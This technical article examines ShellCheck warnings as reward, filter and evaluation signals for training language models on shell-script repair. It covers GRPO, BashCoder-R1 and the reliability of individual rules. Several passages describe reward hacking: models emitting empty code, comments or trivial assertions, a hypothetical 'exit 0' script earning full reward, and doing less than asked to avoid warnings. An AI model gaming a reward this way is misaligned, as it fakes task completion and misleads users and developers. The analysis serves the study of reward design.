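# Static analysis tools such as ShellCheck as reward and quality signals for code repair by language models

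## Static analysis, automated repair and reward

Static analysis is the examination of a program's code without running it. Programmers have used static analysers, the tools that do this, for decades to catch likely faults early. Large language models now write and repair a great deal of code, and their repairs need to be checked. Running an analyser takes little compute and gives the same result every time for the same file, analyser version and settings. Developers can therefore use the results to train a model to repair code, to guide the model while it works, or to decide which of its repairs to accept. However, code can pass an analyser's checks and still be wrong.

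ShellCheck, an open-source analyser for shell scripts, is a convenient example because its rules are public and its output is simple. A shell script is a text file of commands for the shell, the command interpreter of Linux and macOS. People use them to install programs, process data, make backups and run servers, and a mistake in one can delete files.

### What an analyser does

An analyser first parses the code into a tree that records which words are commands, which are arguments and which blocks are nested inside others. It then compares the tree with a list of rules, each of which describes a pattern that tends to cause errors. Where a rule matches, the analyser prints a warning with the rule's code, the line, a severity and a short explanation. An analyser that applies a list of rules in this way is called a linter.

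ShellCheck's README lists the test `[[ $foo==0 ]]` as an example of faulty code. The test is meant to check whether a variable equals zero. Without spaces around `==`, the shell reads the whole expression as a single non-empty string, so the test is true whatever the variable holds. The script runs without an error message and does the wrong thing, but a static analysis rule can find the mistake because it is visible in the text.

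Whether a line of code misbehaves usually depends on what the program does when it runs, and it has been proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program. Designers of analysers therefore have to choose between missing some real faults and producing false positives, which are warnings about correct code. A sound analyser reports every fault of a given type, but produces more false positives. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes security detectors that were built for training a model and lean towards soundness. It contrasts them with existing tools such as GitHub's CodeQL, which prioritise precision, meaning few false positives.

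Shell scripts are hard to analyse statically because a script can build its commands from variables, file names and the output of other programs. ABash, a research analyser for Bash (the usual shell on Linux), can miss bugs and give false warnings, which *ShellFuzzer* (2024) attributes to how dynamic the language is. *DRIVE* (2022) summarises a trial on 49 scripts in which ABash still found bugs in 20, with a tolerable number of false warnings.

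ShellCheck flags some valid code and misses some faults, partly by design. According to its manual, the expression `[ $x= 1 ]` is legal under POSIX, the standard for Unix shells, but ShellCheck rejects it because it is much more likely to be a mistyped comparison. By default, ShellCheck also doesn't report faults in files that a script loads with the `source` command.

### ShellCheck's levels and output

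Vidar Holen develops and maintains ShellCheck with outside contributors. The tool explains beginners' syntax errors that the shell reports only with a cryptic message, points out constructions that make a script behave strangely, and looks for corner cases that could make a working script fail later. Many warnings concern scripts that work today, so a good patch may not visibly change a script's behavior on ordinary inputs.

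ShellCheck gives each issue it reports one of four severity levels, in descending order: error, warning, info and style. Users can set a minimum level, and the default, style, shows everything. The level is set by the rule, regardless of how much harm the issue could do in a particular script. SC2086, the rule against unquoted variables, is rated only info.

ShellCheck can print its warnings as JSON, giving the file, line, column, level, code and message for each. It also returns an exit status of 0 if it finds no issues, 1 if it finds some, and 2 if it could not process some of the files. A training program can count the warnings, check for a single rule, or use only the exit status, as long as it does not treat unprocessed files as clean. For some rules, ShellCheck can also print a patch that fixes the problem, for example by adding missing quotation marks, so a language model is hardly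 necessary for those repairs.

ShellCheck's result for a script also depends on the version used. Its README advises users to install a fixed version, because new releases bring new warnings, which can cause unexpected failures for software teams. Experimental results can be compared only if they come from the same version, since a script may be clean under one release and produce warnings under the next.

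The shell has a much weaker built-in check, `bash -n`, which parses a script without running it and reports syntax errors. It catches an unclosed loop, but it accepts `[[ $foo==0 ]]`, which is valid Bash, and does not open files that the script would load. A parse check can also reject valid code. The documentation for Lintian's *example-shell-script-fails-syntax-check*, a check on Debian packages, mentions false positives on Bash scripts that use extended file patterns. A script can turn these patterns on as it runs, but `bash -n` does not execute the command that does so.

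### Automated repair and the missing tests

Automated program repair systems generate a patch for faulty code, then check whether to accept it. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) describes the typical sequence: locate the fault, gather the surrounding code, generate a patch, then validate it by compiling it, running tests or analysing it further. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) classifies 66 systems, which range from a single prompt to agents that direct the whole process. When the fault is a static analysis warning, it has already been located, because the warning includes the line and the rule.

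The usual check is a set of tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A successful patch makes at least one failing test pass (a fail-to-pass check) and breaks none of the others. *TerraProbe* (2026) describes what researchers call the oracle problem, in which a patch passes every test but still violates the specification, because it fits the tests and not their purpose. Even so, tests, unlike a linter, check how the program behaves when it runs.

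Code often has no tests to run. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (2026) examined 335 repositories of "vibe-coded" software, which people build mostly by instructing a model, and found tests in 52.8% of them, compared with about 90% of popular projects. The share with tests ranged from 20.8% for HTML to 76.9% for Go. These figures are not about shell scripts, and there is reason to expect that fewer scripts have tests.

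*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) explains why shell scripts are hard to test and analyse. A script mostly acts on things outside itself, such as the file system, which are hard to reason about and to restore afterwards. It also has to work later, on different inputs and machines. Usually nobody has written down exactly what it should do, so its author must invent test inputs and build test environments by hand. The commands it calls may also be closed programs whose code no tool can analyse.

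Writing tests for shell scripts takes more work than running ShellCheck, which needs only one command per script. In *BashCoder-R1*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) created tests for 952 shell tasks. They had a language model write each test, ran it in a temporary directory with mock files and dummy programs in place of the real ones, and sent failures back to the model for correction. They then reviewed all 952 test suites by hand.

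### Where a warning can enter

A warning can serve as a reward during training, as feedback to a model while it works, as a filter on patches or training examples, or as a measure in an evaluation. Yu and colleagues used ShellCheck in all four ways. When they prepared their training data, they gave each script that failed `bash -n` or ShellCheck to a language model, which had up to three attempts to correct it, and they discarded the script if it still failed. During training, a clean ShellCheck result counted for part of the model's reward. In their evaluation, they reported the share of generated scripts that produced no warnings.

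A false positive does different damage in each of these uses. In feedback, it can prompt a needless edit, though the model may be able to ignore it. In a filter, it removes a good example. In a reward, it acts repeatedly and trains the model to avoid a harmless construction everywhere. In an evaluation, it lowers the score of good code. When the same analyser supplies both the reward and the evaluation score, a better score shows only that training improved the measure it was optimising. Another check, such as the functional tests that Yu and colleagues also ran, is needed to show that the scripts improved.

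### Reward, GRPO and reward hacking

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program or person gives it a numerical score, called the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. A score of 0.6 is good on a hard task and poor on an easy one, so the training method needs a baseline for comparison. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that several of the studies below use, trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, which serves as the baseline.

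Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without that network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced the method for mathematics. For each prompt the model writes a group of outputs, and the training program scores them all and compares each with the rest. The result of the comparison is the output's advantage:

advantage of output *i* = (reward of output *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

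Suppose a model writes eight repairs of one script, and each repair earns a reward of 1 if it leaves no warnings and 0 otherwise. If four are clean, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the clean repairs get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If only one is clean, it gets about +2.65 and the others about −0.38 each, so a rare success counts for more. Training then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model restrain these changes.

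If the analyser finds all eight repairs clean, or none of them, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal. A rule that the model always or never satisfies is therefore useless for training. The advantage also applies to the whole output, so the edit that removed the warning and an unrelated change three lines below are both reinforced. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two later variants. DAPO drops prompts that yield no successful output, and Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation because that division introduces a bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a small standard deviation produces a large advantage.

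A reward for producing no warnings is only a proxy for the goal of correct code. A model can therefore engage in reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek scored answers by fixed rules when training its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, because it had found that a learned reward model may be open to hacking at scale. An analyser also applies fixed rules, but these have gaps. A script that contains only the line naming its shell triggers no warnings, and a comment can switch a ShellCheck rule off. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues rewarded code quality alone, and the model learned to produce empty code or comments, which have no defects but do nothing. They then added unit tests to the reward.

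### From compiler errors to quality metrics

Learning from a tool's diagnostics predates today's language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction*, Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2018) trained an agent to repair C programs written by students on an introductory course. The agent moved a cursor through the text and inserted, deleted or swapped semicolons, commas, periods, parentheses and braces. It received a small reward for an edit that fixed an error and the largest reward for a program that compiled. The only compiler feedback it received was the number of error messages. It fully repaired 26.6% of 6,975 programs, against 23.3% for DeepFix, a system that learned from worked examples. The agent had few ways to game the reward, because it could edit only those punctuation marks and the environment rejected any edit that added errors.

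In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a reward of +1 if its Python compiled and −1 if it did not. Because a blank string compiles, they counted blank output as a failure and penalised the model for diverging from its initial version. When the model had to complete the last 25 tokens of a function, the share of completions that compiled rose from 46.84% to 94.48%, while their similarity to the original code barely changed, from 64.47 to 64.53. Wang and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that fluency had not suffered, but it also suggests that the model learned very little from the compiler reward about what the code was for.

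Other work used tests to judge code. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) describes how CodeRL trained a second network to predict whether a program would work, which gave the model more frequent feedback than a single result at the end. *CodeRL* (2022) reports quite significant gaps between results on the example tests and on hidden ones, so passing the example tests did not guarantee passing the rest. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) combined the compiler's feedback with scores for how closely the code matched working code in syntax and meaning.

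*Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (Steenhoek, Tufano and colleagues, 2023) introduced Reinforcement Learning from Static Quality Metrics (RLSQM), which uses static quality rules as the reward. A model wrote unit tests in C#, and an analyser checked them for good practices, such as including at least one assertion (a line that checks a result), and for known bad habits, such as repeating the same assertion twice in a row. A test with broken syntax scored −1, a valid test without the desired property 0, and a valid test with it 1. The researchers trained a second model to predict these scores, then used PPO to train the first model to write tests that scored higher.

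In a later version of the paper, Steenhoek and colleagues (2024) report that a reward for assertions alone raised the share of tests containing one from roughly 70% to 92.8%. An assertion that checked nothing of interest received the same reward as a good one. Without a preliminary round of training on good examples, the model began producing repeated assertions, repeated comments or empty tests, and the researchers had to choose among saved versions of the model to avoid this. They left for future work whether the generated tests compile, pass or cover much of the code.

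## Which ShellCheck warnings can be trusted as a signal

ShellCheck has several hundred rules, and some make much better rewards than others. A few flag faults that can wipe a disk and have an obvious repair. Others often flag correct code, or have a standard repair that can break the script. BashCoder-R1 nevertheless treats all the rules alike, and a script with any warning gets none of the ShellCheck part of the reward.

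A rule suits training if it gives the same result for the same script every time and few of its warnings are false positives. The flagged pattern should also lead to a failure that someone can describe and reproduce. The repair should be local, because a model that has to edit distant lines has more chances to break something. The edit that clears the warning should also be unlikely to change what a correct script does. This last condition probably matters most, since rewarding a harmful edit will teach the model to make it wherever the warning appears.

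ShellCheck can give different verdicts on the same script, mostly because of differences in settings. It looks for a `.shellcheckrc` configuration file in the script's directory and every directory above it, so a script can be clean in one folder and produce warnings in another. It also takes default options from an environment variable and adapts its advice to the shell named on the script's first line. ShellCheck's manual gives the example of `(( area = 3.14*r*r ))`. In an `sh` script, this line triggers a portability warning, and in a Bash script, it triggers a warning that Bash does not support decimals. It triggers no warning in a script for `ksh`, a shell that does support them. A training program can avoid these differences by clearing the environment variable, specifying the shell when it runs ShellCheck, and passing `--norc`, which turns off the search for configuration files.

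New releases can also change what an existing rule reports. According to the release notes for ShellCheck *v0.9.0* (2022), that version introduced data-flow analysis, which tracks the values a variable can take through the script. SC2086 now uses this analysis and no longer warns about variables declared as integers. It also gives no warning if a script sets `subdir='example'` and then runs `cd ${subdir}`, because the value contains no spaces or special characters. An optional rule still reports the missing quotes there because, according to ShellCheck's documentation, somebody may change the value later and the analysis is sometimes wrong about what the variable contains.

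### SC2086 step by step

Suppose a script sets `file="my report.txt"` and then runs `rm $file`. The shell splits the value of `$file` at the space, so `rm` receives two arguments, `my` and `report.txt`. It deletes files with those names if they exist and leaves `my report.txt` in place. The shell also treats each piece as a file pattern, in which `*` stands for any text, and replaces the pattern with any file names that match. If the variable held a single `*`, the same command would delete every non-hidden file in the directory.

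Writing `rm "$file"` turns off the splitting and the pattern matching, so `rm` receives the name intact. SC2086 meets every condition in this example because the fault is real, the repair adds two characters to one line, and a script that worked on ordinary file names still works.

It does much worse when a variable holds several arguments on purpose. Suppose a script searches for the word TODO in whatever the user names. For a directory it sets `grep_opts="-r -i"`, which makes the search tool `grep` look through subdirectories and ignore capitals. For a single file it sets `grep_opts=""`. It then runs:

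```
grep $grep_opts TODO "$target"
```

This works because the shell splits the options into `-r` and `-i` for a directory and drops the empty variable for a single file. ShellCheck still reports SC2086, and the obvious repair, quoting the variable, breaks both cases. When `grep_opts` holds the two options, `"$grep_opts"` passes `-r -i` to `grep` as one argument, and `grep` stops with an error because a space is not a valid option. When the variable is empty, the quotes pass an empty argument, which `grep` takes as the text to search for. Every line contains the empty text, so `grep` prints the whole file. It also treats `TODO` as the name of another file to search.

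The right repair is an array, a variable that holds a list. The script sets `grep_opts=(-r -i)` or `grep_opts=()` and runs `grep "${grep_opts[@]}" TODO "$target"`. The shell passes each element as a separate argument, or nothing if the list is empty. ShellCheck's documentation page for the rule, *SC2086*, recommends an array for a string of options and warns that "just quoting this doesn't work". For plain `sh`, which has no arrays, the page suggests a function that builds the argument list.

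ShellCheck gives no SC2086 warning for either the broken repair, `"$grep_opts"`, or the correct one, `"${grep_opts[@]}"`, so a reward based on that warning is the same for both. The broken repair is also easier to find because it only adds quotes on one line, while the array requires changes wherever the script sets the variable. A model that tries both will probably produce the broken repair more often, and training will then reinforce it more often.

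The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, ran into this problem with no reward involved. *lint-shell*, a January 2021 discussion of the project's shell checks, includes a count of 371 reports of SC2086 and 17 of SC2046, the related rule for unquoted command output. That November, in *test* (2021), the developer hebasto proposed enabling both rules and changed the scripts to satisfy them. One script kept the names of two Python packages, `zmq lief`, in a single variable. When hebasto quoted the variable, the installer `pip` rejected the pair as one invalid name. An array worked, but the developers agreed to leave arrays for later and suppress the warning with a comment.

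*refactor* (d0wn3d, April 2026) reports a failure that was harder to notice than the `pip` error. It occurred in a script that could run before developers uploaded their changes, to check that commits to the main branch were signed. The script used `set -- A $LINE` to split a line of input into fields, then looked for the branch name in the fourth. With quotes around `$LINE`, the whole line went into the second field and the fourth was always empty. The script therefore treated every upload as if it did not involve the main branch, and skipped the signature check.

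d0wn3d confirmed that the quotes came from the 2021 change, which means that the fault had gone unreported for more than four years. It may have done no harm, since one maintainer doubted that anybody used the script, and d0wn3d had not tested the proposed repair. The diagnosis is convincing all the same, because a quoted variable of this kind always produces exactly one argument.

Sometimes the best response to SC2086 is to leave the code alone. The script in the Tor Project's *Fix/suppress shellcheck warnings in git-push-all.sh* relies on the shell to split a variable into several branch names. Its developers suppressed the warning and explained in a comment that no branch name contains a space. A reward that penalised every suppression would push a model to change this code, and the easiest change, quoting the variable, would break it.

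### Eight rules compared

Other common rules differ from SC2086 mainly in how often the flagged code is intentional and how easily a repair can go wrong. The table lists the level ShellCheck prints with each warning.

| Rule | Level | Fault | Usual repair | Exceptions and risks | Value as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC2115 | warning | `rm -rf "$dir/"*` deletes from the root directory if `dir` is empty | `"${dir:?}/"*`, which makes the command fail if `dir` is empty | No exceptions listed | High |
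| SC2068 | error | The shell splits the elements of an unquoted `$@` or array again | Add quotes | No exceptions listed | High |
| SC2162 | info | `read` without `-r` alters backslashes in the input | Add `-r` | Input that uses backslashes as escape characters | High |
| SC2164 | warning | The script continues in the wrong directory if `cd` fails | Exit or return when `cd` fails | `set -e` anywhere in the script hides the warning | Medium |
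| SC2086 | info | The shell splits an unquoted variable or expands it as a file pattern | Add quotes | Strings of options, optional arguments | Medium, with a test |
| SC2046 | warning | The shell splits the unquoted output of a command | Add quotes, or use a loop or array | Commands that print several arguments | Medium, with a test |
| SC2154 | warning | The script uses a variable it never assigns | Correct the name | Variables set while the script runs | Low to medium |
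| SC2034 | warning | The script assigns a variable it never uses | Correct the name, or remove the variable | Indirect use, fields left unused on purpose | Low |

SC2115 is close to an ideal signal because its repair changes a script's behaviour only where the original would have started deleting files from the root directory. According to ShellCheck's *SC2115*, the repaired command fails if the variable in the path is empty or unset, and otherwise works as before.

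SC2068 looks like SC2086, but its repair is much safer. `$@` stands for all the arguments given to a script. Quoting it protects each argument from splitting but still passes the arguments separately, according to Code Climate's copy of the ShellCheck documentation. The repair therefore avoids the problem with `$grep_opts`, where quoting merges a list into one item.

The repair for SC2162 is equally mechanical, since ShellCheck's documentation advises using `-r` unless there is a good reason not to. But clearing this warning shows little about the rest of the script. In a patch to a Red Hat script for merging code, Ben Crocker repaired SC2162 and disabled SC2086, but noted that he didn't think the script would ever have worked, before or after ShellCheck's suggested changes.

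ShellCheck's *SC2164* warns about `cd` commands whose failure isn't handled. Such a failure is serious when the next line deletes files, as in the warning's documented example. But the repair, `cd dir || exit`, makes the whole script stop if `cd` fails, and only the script's author knows whether it should. In a discussion of benchmark scripts on the code site of NextGraph, an open-source project, a developer found that three scripts already had `|| exit` and three similar ones did not, and was unsure whether to add it to the others or remove it everywhere and have the scripts exit with an error in another way. ShellCheck also drops the warning if `set -e`, which tells the shell to stop after many kinds of error, appears anywhere in the script, though according to the documentation this won't necessarily prevent the problem.

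The right repair for SC2046 depends on what the substituted command prints. ShellCheck's *SC2046* page recommends quotes for a command that prints one file name and a loop for a command that prints several. It lists `gcc $(pkg-config --libs openssl) client.c` as an exception, where `pkg-config` prints two compiler options, `-lssl -lcrypto`, and quotes would join them into one. A static analyser usually can't determine what an external program will print, so only a test that runs the command can distinguish a good repair from a bad one.

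SC2154 catches misspellings such as `echo "hello $tagret"`, which are real bugs with a one-word repair. To limit false positives, the rule ignores all-caps names, which by convention often come from outside the script. It can still wrongly flag a lowercase variable, because ShellCheck doesn't try to work out assignments that happen only when the script runs, such as those in a sourced file whose name depends on the date. The documentation suggests several ways to silence such a warning, including setting the variable to an empty string, but a model that does this after the real assignment erases the value.

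SC2034 is the weakest signal of the eight. A script can refer to a variable indirectly, by storing its name in another variable, but ShellCheck ignores such references and may report the variable as unused. ShellCheck's *SC2034* calls this an intentional design decision, because indirect references cannot be resolved in general and the tool's makers preferred some false alarms to missed bugs. That choice is sensible for programmers, who can dismiss the warning, but using the warning as a reward trains a model to delete variables that the script needs. False alarms arise easily. The repair proposed for the Bitcoin script, for example, read the fields into named variables, which satisfied SC2086, but ShellCheck then reported the variable for a field that the script did not need, and d0wn3d suppressed that warning.

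Even when SC2034 finds a real bug, the easiest edit may not repair it. The documentation's example sets `foo=42` and then prints `"$FOO"`, a different variable because shell variable names are case-sensitive. The right repair is to print `"$foo"`. Deleting the line `foo=42` also clears the warning, and SC2154 does not report that `FOO` is unassigned, because its name is all capitals. ShellCheck then gives no warnings, but the script prints an empty line.

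### Severity thresholds

Severity is a poor basis for selecting rules, though it is the simplest. With the option `--severity=warning`, ShellCheck reports only errors and warning-level issues. A sample configuration in the ShellCheck README includes this setting as an option for automatic checks, and a team building a reward might well copy it. The setting would hide SC2086 and SC2162, which ShellCheck reports at info level. A model could then write `rm $file` in every script without losing any reward, but it would still be penalized for SC2034, which has acknowledged false positives.

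There is little reason to expect ShellCheck's severity levels to suit training. *Bash in the Wild* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2022), a study of more than a million scripts, found no official definition of the difference between error, warning and info, so it counted all three together and left out only style.

Choosing rules by code is better. The `--include` option limits the report to a list of rules, so a training program can reward repairs of SC2115, SC2068 and SC2162 and ignore SC2034. It could add SC2086 and SC2046 for scripts that have tests. But an include list also leaves out the codes for syntax errors, so a script that ShellCheck cannot parse may look clean. The program therefore needs a separate syntax check, such as `bash -n`.

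### ShellCheck's automatic fixes

With `--format=diff`, ShellCheck prints its suggested fixes as a diff, which tools such as `git apply` can apply to the script. These fixes are enough when a warning has only one sensible repair, such as adding quotes around a single file name.

ShellCheck's patch for the example script in its manual does not fully repair the script. The script loops over playlists with `for f in $(ls *.m3u)` and searches each one with `grep -qi hq.*mp3 $f`. The patch only changes `$f` to `"$f"`. The new quotes don't help with file names that contain spaces, because the loop has already split them, so `my list.m3u` still reaches `grep` as two separate names. The script also prints its result in single quotes, which stop the shell from replacing variables, so the message contains the characters `$f` instead of the playlist's name. Repairing the script properly means rewriting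 the loop and the message, which a language model could do.

Like a careless model, ShellCheck's automatic fixes can break intentional word splitting. The fix for SC2086 adds quotes, so applying it to `grep $grep_opts` produces the broken repair described above. A language model can instead check how the script builds the variable and choose an array. A reward for a clean report does not encourage this better repair, because the automatic fix earns the same reward.

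ShellCheck's own patches are a good baseline for any trained model. If a model clears most SC2086 warnings, that means little without a comparison to `shellcheck --format=diff` on the same scripts. Warnings are more informative when ShellCheck offers no fix, or when its fix changes what a working script does.

### How common the warnings are, and how often they mark bugs

Public shell scripts provide many examples for training. Dong and colleagues collected 1,352,768 Bash scripts from public GitHub repositories and ran ShellCheck on them. Of these, 80.9% had at least one report above style level, compared with 53.5% of a separate set of 14,387 scripts from the 1,000 most popular shell repositories. Longer scripts tended to have more reports, with a correlation of 0.38.

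The most common rule in the larger set was SC2164, which flags an unchecked `cd` and appeared in 21.5% of scripts. SC2046 followed with 20.9%, then SC2162 with 12%, SC2155 with 8.7% and SC2068 with 6%. SC2155 flags lines that declare a variable and assign it a command's output in one step, which hides whether the command failed.

SC2086 is oddly missing from this list. Dong and colleagues counted info-level reports, which include SC2086, and used it as their example of ShellCheck's output. In Bitcoin Core's scripts it was over 20 times as common as SC2046. Even if the five listed rules never appeared in the same script, they would cover only 69.1% of scripts, so other rules must account for at least 11.8 points of the 80.9%. SC2086 is an obvious candidate, and the ranking is probably not a reliable guide to how common it is.

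The same study found arrays in only about 10% of the scripts in the larger set and 15% of those from popular repositories. Scripts without arrays therefore far outnumber scripts with them in public training data, which may make a model trained on it less likely to repair `$grep_opts` correctly.

Dong and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen commits (recorded changes to a project) whose descriptions suggested a bug fix, and found 182 real bugs. Of these, 122 were errors in the script's own logic, 57 were misuses of Bash or its commands, and 3 were syntax errors. Quoting errors were the most common misuse, with 9 bugs.

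ShellCheck could catch most of the bugs caused by missing quotes, but did less well on those caused by mixing up single and double quotes. Another 8 bugs involved files and directories, often because the script assumed that something existed, which ShellCheck does not check. It also could not detect the 6 permission bugs, and it caught very few of the 6 involving command options.

Quoting accounted for about 5% of the genuine bugs, and faulty program logic for two thirds. The sample is small and contains only bugs that developers noticed and fixed, so it may underrepresent faults that appear only with unusual file names. The study also doesn't show what share of ShellCheck's warnings mark bugs, because the researchers counted warnings in one dataset and bugs in another. That share would be more useful for a reward. The study does show that a script with no warnings can still contain most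 of the kinds of bug that developers fix.

### What a count of warnings would pay for

A reward could give the model a point for each warning it removes. Its effect would depend on which warnings are most common in the code that models write. The best evidence on this comes from Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits that five AI coding assistants had made in 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran static analysers on the code before and after each commit, and attributed new issues to the assistant if they were on lines the commit had changed.

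The assistants introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain but do not necessarily cause a failure. Correctness issues made up 6.0% and security issues 4.7%. The most frequent smell was code that catches every kind of error, followed by unused variables and unused arguments. More than four fifths of the correctness issues were references to something undefined, which can crash a program.

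If each warning removed earned one point, almost nine tenths of the available reward would come from removing code smells, and a model could collect that share without repairing any undefined variables. Deleting an unused argument would earn as much as closing a security hole and is usually easier, so the reward would do little to encourage the harder repair. The count would also include false positives, which made up about 14% of the 99 reported issues that two of the researchers checked by hand.

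Such a reward would mostly teach assistants to remove code smells, which they already do fairly well. Liu and colleagues found that the assistants' commits removed slightly more smells than they added, 439,817 against 432,748. But the commits introduced more correctness and security issues than they fixed, with about 1.5 times as many security issues introduced as fixed. All 28,931 correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, or about 0.5% of the total, so a training set drawn at random from such commits would contain few examples of the faults that matter most. Developers could compensate by giving correctness and security rules more weight and by choosing more examples that break them.

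The proportions would be different for shell scripts, which the study did not cover. The common ShellCheck rules concern split file names, failed directory changes and altered input, which are all more closely tied to real failures than an unused argument is. But a plain count of warnings would still reward a model equally for deleting an unused variable (SC2034) and for preventing a script from erasing a disk (SC2115).

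## Training shell-script models on ShellCheck's verdict

A reward can also depend only on whether a script has any warnings, not on how many. Yu and colleagues trained BashCoder-R1 this way. It writes new Bash scripts from task descriptions and doesn't repair existing ones, so its results are only indirect evidence about repair. In *SLMFix*, Fu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to repair code, including Bash commands written by other models, but for Bash they used only ShellCheck's syntax errors.

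### BashCoder-R1's three training stages

Yu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a freely available coding model with 7 billion parameters. In the first stage, they trained it to predict the next token in 676,524 Bash scripts and 300,000 samples of other code, mathematics and ordinary text. They derived the scripts from Dong and colleagues' GitHub collection, where four in five scripts had warnings, so this stage probably taught the model some patterns that ShellCheck flags.

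The second stage used 12,334 worked examples, each with a task, a chain of reasoning and a finished script. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, drafted the examples, and experienced system administrators revised them. Every script parsed and had no ShellCheck warnings, so the model was learning to imitate clean scripts before it received any reward.

In the third stage, Yu and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 1,824 of the same tasks, chosen for their long reasoning and complicated code. The model wrote eight answers per task in each of five passes, or about 73,000 scored scripts in total.

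### The reward and a worked example

Three checks make up the reward, and each gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure:

reward = 0.3 × (the script parses) + 0.5 × (ShellCheck gives no warnings) + 0.2 × (the format is right)

The format check requires a block of reasoning with at least three distinct steps, followed by the script in a separate block. ShellCheck has the largest weight because, Yu and colleagues argue, a single defect can compromise an entire system.

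The reward probably counts ShellCheck's info-level reports, even though the paper describes a passing script as one with "no errors or warnings". The first fault the paper says the check catches is an unquoted variable, which ShellCheck reports at info level, and the paper's evaluation also counts info-level reports.

Suppose the model writes four answers to one task, all in the right format.

| Script | Parses | Warnings | Reward | Advantage |
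|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0 | 1.0 | +1.57 |
| B | Yes | 1 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| C | Yes | 12 | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| D | No | Not clean | 0.2 | −1.22 |

The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation about 0.287, so A's advantage is (1.0 − 0.55) / 0.287, or about 1.57. Training makes A much more likely and D much less likely. B and C get the same small negative advantage, although B needs only one more pair of quotation marks and C has twelve warnings. Removing eleven of those twelve warnings would not increase the reward.

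The result for C also depends on the other scripts in its group. If A had a warning too, the rewards would be 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2. The three scripts that parse would then each have an advantage of about +0.58, and training would make the script with twelve warnings more likely.

### A reward with no test of function

This reward does not depend on whether the script performs the task. A script containing only `exit 0`, after three plausible steps of reasoning, would parse, produce no warnings and score 1.0, while a script that did everything the user asked but left one variable unquoted would score 0.5.

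A model could also exploit the reward more subtly, by doing slightly less than the user asked. Dong and colleagues found that longer scripts tend to have more warnings, so leaving out an awkward feature makes a clean result more likely. Yu and colleagues mention a different risk, that the model may write working but overly verbose scripts.

They already had some of what they needed to check whether a script did its job. When they prepared the multi-line examples for the second stage, they had a language model write an executable test for each script and ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a script can do no damage. The tasks for the reinforcement stage came from the same set. Using those tests in the reward would have meant running tens of thousands of scripts. A test written around one script may also reject another that does the same job differently, but even an imperfect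 test would have caught `exit 0`.

Three things made that kind of collapse unlikely. GRPO can reinforce only what the model writes, and a model that has just learned from 12,334 complete scripts will rarely write an empty one. An empty script also scores no better than a clean script that does the task, so it gains an advantage only when clean scripts are scarce. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also about a thirtieth of the one in the supervised stage.

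Yu and colleagues also penalised the model for drifting from its supervised version, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, multiplied by 0.001. *unix-ctf* (2026) describes GRPO training on Unix tasks that sets the KL penalty to zero and discards every group in which all eight attempts earned the same reward. In that training, the model earned points for techniques it completed in a running system and lost points for wrong answers, so it couldn't score well by doing nothing. Removing the penalty would be riskier with a reward based only on static checks.

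### What the reinforcement stage added

Yu and colleagues evaluated the model on BashBench, their own set of 952 tasks: 773 that call for a single line and 179 that call for a longer script. They also trained versions of the model with one or two stages left out. In the table, a clean script is one that parses and has no ShellCheck warnings.

| Training stages | Clean, single-line | Clean, multi-line | Passed functional tests, multi-line |
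|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.67% | 12.29% | 91.06% |
| Reinforcement only | 43.21% | 26.26% | 89.39% |
| Worked examples only | 54.46% | 53.07% | 90.50% |
| Worked examples, reinforcement | 80.47% | 67.60% | 92.74% |
| Pre-training, worked examples | 66.24% | 45.25% | 90.50% |
| All three | 95.99% | 79.33% | 93.85% |

The last two rows give the fairest measure of the reinforcement stage. It raised the share of clean scripts by about 30 points on single-line tasks and 34 points on multi-line tasks. The functional pass rate did not fall, and on single-line tasks it rose slightly, from 91.85% to 93.01%.

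This comparison removes the whole reinforcement stage, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ShellCheck's part of the reward. The parse check is unlikely to explain the gain, though, because the share of scripts that parsed rose by less than two percentage points on either kind of task. Training a version with ShellCheck's weight set to zero would show how much of the gain depends on ShellCheck.

Reinforcement alone did much worse. Applied directly to the original model, it doubled the share of clean multi-line scripts but slightly lowered the share of clean single-line ones. Part of the reason may be that GRPO depends on groups containing both clean and faulty scripts. If a model writes a clean script 12.29% of the time and every task is equally hard, about 35% of its groups of eight will contain no clean script. At 45.25%, the rate after pre-training and worked examples, that share falls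 below 1%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true figures are higher, but a model that starts with more clean scripts clearly gives GRPO more to reinforce.

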